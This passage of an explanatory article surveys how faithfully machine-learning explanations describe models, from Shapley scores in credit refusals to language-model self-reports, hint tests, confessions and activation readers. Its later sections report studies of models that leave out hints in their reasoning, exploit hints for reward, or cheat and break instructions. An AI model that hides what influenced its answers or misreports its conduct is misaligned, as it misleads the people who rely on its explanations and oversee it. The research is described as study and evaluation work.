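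*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports that training an explainer for an image network took about four and a half hours on four graphics processors. The explainer saved enough time to make up for its training after roughly 1,000 to 19,000 explanations, depending on the slower method it replaced. At the bank's volume, even 19,000 would take just over three weeks. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar explainer for text that learns from scores computed in advance. *GRAIL* (2026) describes one for time series that was between 33 and 257 times faster on average than the full calculation, but somewhat less faithful.

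The explainer is now a network that nobody can read, and its errors add to any problem with the scores it imitates. The bank could check it by recomputing a random sample of explanations the slow way. That would measure how well the explainer reproduces Shapley scores, but not how well those scores describe the bank's network.

### Deleting the inputs that ranked highest

If an explainer ranks inputs correctly, removing the top ones should change the output most. In a deletion test, researchers remove inputs in ranked order, plot the output after each removal and measure the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so the area is small. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the inputs back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the curve rise early and the area is large. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from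 the insertion area to get a single score. Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP did better than integrated gradients and GradCAM on tests of this kind with images.

But a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the output may fall because of the hole rather than the loss of what was there. A test called ROAR (remove and retrain) therefore removes the top-ranked inputs from the training data too and retrains the network. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a later finding that the shape of the holes can reveal the right class, so the retrained network may do well for the wrong reason. Retraining also produces a different network from the one in use, and outsiders usually can't do it. Those who keep the original network have to choose what to fill the holes with, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found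 that this choice heavily affects which explainer ranks best.

Even without holes, tests can contradict each other. Suppose a network refuses anyone who has large debts or has recently moved, and both are true of an applicant. An explanation that names only the debts gets a perfect score on a sufficiency test, because the debts alone still lead to a refusal. It gets the worst possible score on a comprehensiveness test, because the network still refuses the applicant when the debts are removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two tests, and a third that compares scores with measured changes in the output, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies the explanation's claim and the comparisons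 relevant to it.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps without deletion. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change drastically when random numbers replace the learned weights. The researchers randomised image networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after.

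Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as the weights were randomised, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a neural network. A doctor may therefore trust a map for neatly tracing the lung when it shows only the edges in the X-ray.

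Other researchers questioned how general these failures are. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a different map for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the result depends on how the researchers randomise the weights. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful on some tasks. Passing the test also proves little, because a method that converted the weights into meaningless scores would pass.

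### Six explainers, one defendant

Explainers often disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where one method scored a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another as a reason against it.

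Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on several models. For a neural network trained on criminal records with seven facts per defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit files, which had twenty facts per applicant. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, hardly agreed at all (0.001).

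Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For example, debt can have a slope of zero and an integrated gradient of 20 points, and both figures are correct. But users seldom choose a method for what it measures. In 86 per cent of responses in a follow-up study, people either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. A model's maker can also make these explainers misleading.

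*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them. This gives up the main advantage of attaching an explainer, which is leaving the model unchanged. Two explainers can also agree and both be wrong.

### Same score, opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that a class of feature attribution methods can't be relied on for the inferences people most want to draw.

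The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. *Complete* means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. *Linear* means if the model adds up a separate function of each fact, a fact's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the fact can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

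Suppose two networks read only debt, and both give an applicant a risk of 31 per cent and have an average output of 11 per cent. Completeness fixes the score for debt at the applicant's output minus the average output, so debt scores +20 points in each. Near the applicant's level of debt, the risk rises with debt in one network and falls in the other. Differences elsewhere in the two curves keep the averages equal. An applicant who sees only "+20" can't tell whether paying off some of the debt would lower the predicted risk.

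Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. Anyone who uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours therefore faces the limit

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates of correct answers for each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all the models. Flipping a coin does equally well.

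Real networks might not resemble the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output responded to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. The networks were small, but nothing suggests that larger ones would be easier to explain.

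The theorem leaves several things possible. All these methods work on models that are plain weighted sums, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, people can run the model on altered inputs and look at the results. If the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the input, then *n* runs at random points within a distance *δ* will detect a response of size *ε* with a probability of

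1 − (1 − 2*ε*/*Lδ*)ⁿ

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, each run has a 40 per cent chance of detecting the response, so five runs detect it 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs need roughly 20,000.

SHAP's arithmetic remains correct despite the theorem. A score of +20 correctly measures how far this applicant's risk is above the average, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast of what would happen if the debt changed. This supports Chen and colleagues' defence, which is to decide what the scores are for before choosing how to compute them.

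*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when facts carry overlapping information, as income and rent do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Equally accurate networks can rely on different facts, so if the bank retrains its network, the reasons in its letters may change even if its accuracy stays the same. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, but that scoring groups of inputs can succeed.

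### Which applicants to compare with

American lenders need such scores to choose the principal reasons for a refusal letter, and two papers from late 2026 show how much the result depends on the choices made in computing them. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files with known true risk. They trained a model made of decision trees and used Shapley scores to divide the gap between each refused applicant and a group who only just passed.

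The trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason for 93.2 per cent of refusals when both used the same comparison group, so errors in the model mattered fairly little. The choice of comparison group mattered more. Sudjianto and Burakov first compared each refused applicant with a broad group of applicants who had narrowly passed. When they used only the most similar of these instead, the leading reason changed in 32 per cent of refusals, which would be 96,000 letters a year at the bank's volume.

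In the most striking case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Members of the broad group used just as much of their available credit on average, but only about half had paid late, so the late payment was the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27 per cent of their credit, so credit use became the leading reason. Both statements are true, and the commentary to Regulation B also describes a comparison with all applicants, so lenders with identical models could give different reasons and each cite the commentary.

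Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure, which ranks reasons for denial by their Shapley scores against a single reference applicant. The bank's illustration used a well-qualified applicant as the reference, but Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, because the denial letter has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short.

They also found a problem that a better reference would not solve. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley scores divide the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a letter that lists two reasons names the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the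 items in the letter. If that figure had been entered wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

The bank could find such cases by running its network on counterfactuals for every refusal. With 20 facts, changing each one alone and each pair together takes 210 runs per refusal, or 63 million a year for 300,000 refusals. That is about a sixth of the lowest figure for Kernel SHAP. The single changes would show the effect of correcting the credit use. The pairs would show a penalty that no single change can remove because it applies when either of two facts is bad. The bank still has to choose the replacement values, but it can print them in the letter so that a regulator can repeat the test.

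## Models that state their reasons in words

If the refusal letter ranks existing debts first, the applicant may ask whether those debts would matter less after two more years at the same address. A list of scores doesn't contain the answer, so with an attached explainer, the bank has to run another calculation and have someone put the result into words. If a language model had assessed the application, the applicant or the loan officer could ask it directly.

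*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-reports are easy to read, can express complicated relationships, and let users question the model further. For example, "Your debts counted heavily because you have just moved" describes a joint effect of the debts and the move, which Shapley scores would divide between the two facts. The bank doesn't have to build or train anything extra, and the same request works for a loan, a contract or a patient's notes. A 150-word explanation takes about 200 passes through the model, one per token, which is far fewer than Kernel SHAP needs.

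The weakness of this approach is that a language model learns to write explanations mostly from text in which people explain things to each other. This text teaches the model what a good reason for refusing a loan sounds like, but not what happened in its own layers when it refused a particular applicant.

### Sentences about birds

Networks that explain their predictions in sentences are older than today's language models. In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues built a network that named the species of a bird in a photograph and then wrote a sentence giving visible features as the reason. The part that wrote the sentence received the image features and the predicted species. It learned from descriptions by people who had looked at the photographs but knew nothing about the classifier. During training it also received a reward when a separate program could identify the species from the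 sentence, which led it to mention distinctive features, such as a red head, rather than features all birds share, such as wings.

Hendricks and colleagues aimed to produce justifications rather than what they called introspective explanations, which describe how a network reached its output. If the classifier had recognised a bird from the reeds behind it, the generated sentence could still have mentioned the bird's red head.

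In 2018 Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues applied the idea to text with e-SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with explanations written by people. The network decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If a fisherman is using a phone in the first sentence and sleeping in the second, the sentences contradict each other, and the explanation might be that nobody uses a phone while asleep.

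Camburu and colleagues tried the task in two orders. In one design, a network predicted the relation and then explained it, much like the bird network. In the other, a first network wrote the explanation and a second predicted the relation from the explanation alone. The second design is therefore self-explaining in the strict sense, but it has the same weakness as the selectors that choose a few words from a beer review. If explanations of contradictions usually begin with "nobody can", the second network can predict the relation from those two words without using the rest.

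### Elton's relatedness score

The lung-nodule networks that Elton criticised also make their prediction without using the explanation. His remedy combines the mutual information between each branch's output and the activations they share into a score for each attribute *A*:

*R*(*A*) = MI(*L*₁, *D*) × MI(*L*₁, *A*) + MI(*L*₂, *D*) × MI(*L*₂, *A*) + …

where *D* is the diagnosis and *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are the shared activations. An attribute scores highly if the activations that carry information about it also carry information about the diagnosis. Suppose there are two activations, whose mutual information with the diagnosis is 0.5 and 0.1. If the figures for roundness are 0.4 and 0, roundness scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.20. If the figures for a sharp margin are 0 and 0.6, it scores only 0.06, although the network may predict it just as well.

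Elton also suggests training a second model to predict the diagnosis from the attribute scores alone. If the second model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using information that the attributes leave out. The network should also report the uncertainty of both its diagnosis and its explanation, and warn the doctor when a scan is unlike its training data.

Elton proposed all this without an experiment, and the score has limitations. It takes the activations one at a time, so if the diagnosis depends on whether two activations match, each alone may carry no information about the diagnosis, and every attribute then scores zero. Estimating the probabilities is also difficult, as Elton acknowledges. The score also works only for explanations made of fixed quantities, such as roundness, and a free-form sentence about a loan has no such quantity to compare with the activations.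 People who test language models therefore usually change the input instead and see how the answer and the explanation change.

### Why the car stopped

If a model has to compute its decision from its explanation, researchers don't need to measure whether the two are related. A recent example is CW-Net, a system for self-driving cars that Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. It displays short phrases such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" while the car drives.

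The phrases come from a concept classifier in the middle of the planner, the neural network that chooses the car's path, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The last part of the planner must use those concepts to decide what the car does next, so the car does not describe its reasons the way a chatbot would. CW-Net is a concept bottleneck fitted to an existing network. Its designers trained it on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.

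A car with CW-Net drives with a changed planner, and the explanations describe that planner, although MIT News describes the original model as unaltered. The change seems to affect driving only slightly. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, one of the paper's senior authors, puts the difference in driving performance at less than 1 per cent.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator blamed the cone. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, and the display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that was not there. In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. After seeing this, the safety driver became more careful around cyclists, which later analysis showed was right. The display was correct about the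 planner, but it could not explain the stop, because an emergency system separate from the planner had braked.

Tomov contrasts CW-Net's explanations with natural-language ones, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate. CW-Net's explanations are more closely linked to its decisions, but they are limited to a fixed vocabulary. Leakage is possible, as in any concept bottleneck, and a passenger can't use the display to find out what it would have shown if the road had been wet.

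### Before the answer or after it

A language model uses the same network to write its answer and its reasons, with no separate branch for explanations. It writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far. The reasons can come after the answer, when somebody asks for them, or before it, as text the model writes while working towards the answer. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, and developers now train many models to write long ones.

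An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, although it may still correctly describe what did. Reasoning text can influence the answer because it is part of the model's input when the model generates the answer. But the loan application is still part of that input too, and it may have made a refusal likely from the start, with the model then writing reasoning that leads to one. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested the influence of reasoning in Claude models by cutting it short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

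Some designs ensure that the stated reasoning produces the answer. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate each question into a small computer program, then ran the program to get the answer. The program accurately shows how the computer solved the problem, but not how the model decided what to write in the program. The approach works only for questions that a program can express, which excludes most open-ended ones.

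### A note from the branch manager

Suppose a model approves a loan application but refuses it when somebody adds a note to the file that reads "the branch manager would refuse this one". The note changed the answer, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. If the model cites only the applicant's debts, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased language models towards particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause.

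In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions to test whether models trained to reason at length would acknowledge using them. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more faithful. In a further experiment, a model that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

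Both studies are about models that newer ones have replaced. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on twelve reasoning models with downloadable weights, from nine families, including some models released only a few months earlier. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that had one. In those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 per cent of the time, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and 89.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

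The best newer models therefore do much better than those of 2025, but unevenly. Across all twelve models, hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the time, and hints about what the user believed, like the manager's note, 53.9 per cent. Young also searched for words that showed awareness of the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks that the models suppress the information when they write for the user. The final answers may also omit it because they are short and leave out most things. Either way, a bank that takes its letters from the final answer alone would lose many of the acknowledgements the model had made.

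The percentages depend on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for hints about the user's beliefs, two of them agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The percentages also depend on whether the hint is harmful or helpful. In another experiment that Young describes, with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

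A hint test also covers only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, so a model that mentioned every note in the file, including those it ignored, would get a perfect score. Mayne and colleagues argue that these tests are running out of usable cases because the strongest models now seldom fall for such hints. A model that the manager's note can't sway may still explain an ordinary refusal wrongly, but a hint test can't detect the error.

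### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the sum, somewhere in the low nineties. The other worked out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two results gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method that children learn at school. It said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will get 95, but it is not a faithful account of what the model did. The model had presumably learned the description from texts that explain addition, while training had separately produced whatever method gave correct sums.

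Changing the input would hardly have revealed that the model's description of its steps was wrong. If 59 becomes 60, the schoolbook method gives 96, and so does the model. The description predicts the model's answers as long as the model adds correctly. It would mislead only someone who relied on the steps, such as an engineer trying to work out which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

### Guessing the next answer

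For many purposes, an explanation only needs to help people predict the model's behaviour. The refused applicant mostly wants to know what the bank's model would do with a different application, and a loan officer wants to know which other applicants it would refuse. Mayne and colleagues therefore count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This standard is looser than requiring the explanation to describe what produced the output, and the schoolbook account of addition could meet it.

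Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in one or two facts.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to this new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

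The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 points, or 30 per cent of the possible 30 points.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped slightly less. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen 3 family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

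Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have gained 77.8 per cent. The explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, less than half of that.

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2's explanations and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5's. In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. If it had followed its stated principle, it would have driven on both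 times.

Mayne and colleagues found that, for predictions of income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The failures were therefore not concentrated where a model might be expected to hide something, such as an effect of race or sex. They conclude that the models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the most relevant facts. The results for moral dilemmas fit this conclusion less well, since their average gain was the lowest of any dataset, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

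This is better evidence about today's models than the hint tests provide, because it doesn't require the models to make mistakes. But it covers only yes-or-no questions built from tables of facts, with no incentive for misleading answers. The gains are averages, and Mayne and colleagues warn that they may not be enough where a single failure is serious. The predictions also came from other language models, which may read explanations differently than people do.

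Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to variants of yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without GPT-4's explanations to 63.4 per cent with them, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time, but a plausible and uninformative explanation would produce the same pattern of much higher confidence with almost no gain in accuracy.

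The language models that made the same predictions gained 15 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on how capable they were. Reasoning text and explanations that came after the answer produced similar gains. On the questions people also answered, the language model matched their predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, so its gains are a poor guide to how much explanations help people.

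People did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would also judge police officers to be in danger. GPT-4 is an old model and the study was small, so the figures may not hold for current models.

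### Rewarding the word that changed the answer

If models' default explanations are only partly faithful, developers can try to train for faithfulness. Ordinary training needs correct examples to imitate, and nobody has a collection of true explanations. The correct explanation also depends on the model, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's. But anyone can test a model's explanation by changing the input and checking whether its answer changes.

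Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used this to make training examples. For a short text such as "I hate waking up early", they blanked out one word at a time and measured how far the model's confidence in its own answer fell:

influence of a word = *p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text without the word)

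The word with the largest fall, here probably "hate", became the model explanation. Two versions of Tulu 2, a language model based on Llama 2, were then trained on 50,000 such examples. Some versions learned to name the word, some to blank it out, and some to replace it with a word that would reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it indicated reversed the model's answer.

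The larger version, with 13 billion parameters, gave these shares of faithful explanations before and after training:

| Task for the model | Social media posts | Sentence pairs | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank out the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

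Seven of the nine shares rose. The explanations caused the rise, since training on only the correct answers to the tasks did little to raise the shares and often lowered them. Models that had learned to name words also got better at blanking them out and replacing them. Only the improvement in naming words carried over reliably to other kinds of text, and the gains were small, at 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points for a model trained on social media posts.

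The figures are low partly because of the test. Even the examples that Doi and colleagues constructed for the larger model's naming task passed it only 30.4 per cent of the time. If a post contains both "hate" and "awful", removing either word leaves the answer unchanged, so no single word can count as a faithful explanation. The method in effect trains the model to imitate a feature attribution of itself, so it has the same difficulties as feature attribution when several words jointly cause an answer. Tulu 2 is several generations old, and the method needs some of the model's original training data to keep the model from losing other skills.

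Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, let the model write freely and rewarded it for mentioning the right thing. One of their examples is a question about why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers the question, say "to be helpful".
2. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. If the answer is now "to take credit", the word was influential.
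3. In a new conversation, the model sees the altered question with its own answer and writes 16 explanations.
4. An explanation earns 1 if it mentions an influential word or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.
5. The training makes explanations that earned more than the average of the 16 more likely in future.

The inserted word changed the answer in half of the examples. A model that always mentioned the word would therefore be right half the time, as would one that never did. A second version of the experiment inserted phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

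The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For single words, the correlation reached 0.536 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for that of Qwen 3. If the models mentioned half of the insertions, they would have correctly mentioned or omitted an insertion about 77 and 70 per cent of the time. For the phrases about other people's beliefs, Cheah and colleagues report correlations of 0.664 and 0.607. They report the same two figures for a different kind of training, in which the model only answered yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. One pair may be a mistake, so the figures for single words are safer to rely on.

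After the yes-or-no training, the models' answers about single words reached correlations above 0.5 with the truth. But when asked to explain their decisions, these models still left out the influential word or wrote that it had not affected the decision. A model can apparently identify what changed its answer without using this information in its explanation, so the reward has to apply to the explanation itself.

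The models learned a fairly narrow skill. Llama transferred a little of it from single words to other people's opinions (a correlation of 0.178), but not in the other direction, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they predicted that an insertion had no influence. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention the wrong thing, but they give the reader less information.

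Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem. Before training, they determined which insertions influenced the model's answers, and they did not update these labels as the model changed. After training, "secretly" may no longer change the answer, but the reward is still calculated as if it did. Part of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations. They also did not measure whether the training made the models worse at answering the questions. The check for mentions only looks for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation that denied the word's influence would count as mentioning it.

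The bank could use the method with real facts instead of inserted words. It would change the applicant's debts or address, see which changes reversed the refusal, and reward explanations that named them. The model would then learn to report the factors somebody thought to vary, but the experiments so far give little reason to expect it to report the others.

### Confessions

A model may also leave something out because admitting it would lower its reward. If one score covers both the answer and the explanation, a model that guessed a figure scores higher by presenting the guess confidently, as long as the grader doesn't notice. OpenAI tried to remove this incentive in its work on "confessions", published in December 2025.

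OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its main answer, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that skipped half of an applicant's bank statements could therefore admit this without lowering its reward for the assessment. OpenAI tested the model in situations that can lead models to make things up, break instructions or cheat. When the model misbehaved, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

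A confession is mainly about what the model did wrong and covers the reasons for an ordinary decision only in passing. It depends on a grader that can tell an honest report from a false one, and a grader can more easily check whether the model broke an instruction than how much an applicant's debts affected its decision. Even an honest model can't report information it lacks. If a model adds 36 and 59 through two parallel computations but has no access to them when it writes, it may honestly but wrongly say that it carried the 1.

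## Attached language models that describe a model's internal activations

Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition as the schoolbook method, but researchers who traced its activations found that it used a different method. An *activation reader* is a language model that developers train to describe another model's activations in words, so it can draw on evidence that a self-report omits. If a bank assessed loan applications with a language model, an activation reader might reveal that an applicant's recent move affected a refusal, even though the model's own explanation mentioned only debts. The loan officer could also question the activation reader in ordinary English.

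Like other attached explainers, the reader leaves the bank's model unchanged, but it can write fluent sentences that are false.

### Questions to an oracle

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers that answer questions. To use one, an engineer runs the bank's model on an application and copies the activations at a few tokens from one layer. The engineer then writes a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is the applicant in debt?", in which each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. At an early layer of the oracle, software adds the copied activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at that position:

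*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars stand for length. If *h* has length 10 and *v* has length 50, the software shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different layers are added at a similar strength.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read, and trains on about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model has received, such as what tone to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the positions the activations came from, which needs no labels and works with any text.

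Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on tasks unlike these. In one, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle received activations only from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". For the open models, it identified details such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it identified them 35 per cent of the time.

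The oracles must have obtained some of this from the activations, because the answers were not in the text. They matched or beat earlier methods of looking inside the model on all four main tasks. Still, most of their answers about the secret words and the invented people were wrong, and they gave these answers without any warning because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

### The nearby text

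An oracle that has learned to recover neighbouring words can answer many questions by paraphrasing those words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a critique presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this text inversion. If the application mentions a car loan, the oracle can reply that the bank's model was considering the car loan, whether or not the loan affected the decision. The oracle can also answer from its general knowledge without using the activations.

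The critique tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where neighbouring words give no help, and they performed at or near chance on all three:

- Before the model had written its answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle had to predict it. It gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- The oracle had to detect when a model had changed its answer to suit the user, although its written reasoning never mentioned the user.
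- When a logic puzzle lacked a key fact, the oracle had to identify what was confusing the model.

The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and pressing for detail produced confident but made-up claims. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They could also detect a slight artificial change to a model's activations before it showed in the model's text. The critique recommends that researchers routinely ask the same questions without supplying activations, to see how much the activations contribute.

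Some newer methods are designed to limit invented details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model converts the activation back into text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text alone, so a question about debts can't prompt the first model to invent some. But the first model's task is to reconstruct the source text, which is deliberate text inversion. The method is therefore better suited to questions about what the bank's model has read than to questions about why it refused.

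Another approach is to estimate how far to trust each answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of doing this. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Where an auditor could list the possible answers in advance, as the bank could with the facts in a loan file, scoring each one worked better still. However, agreement can't reveal a consistent error. If an oracle gives the same few numbers for every sum, its sampled answers will often match even when they are wrong.

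### From activation to text and back

Oracles learn from questions whose answers somebody already knows, which limits what researchers can train them on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for such answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If *r*(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, training minimises

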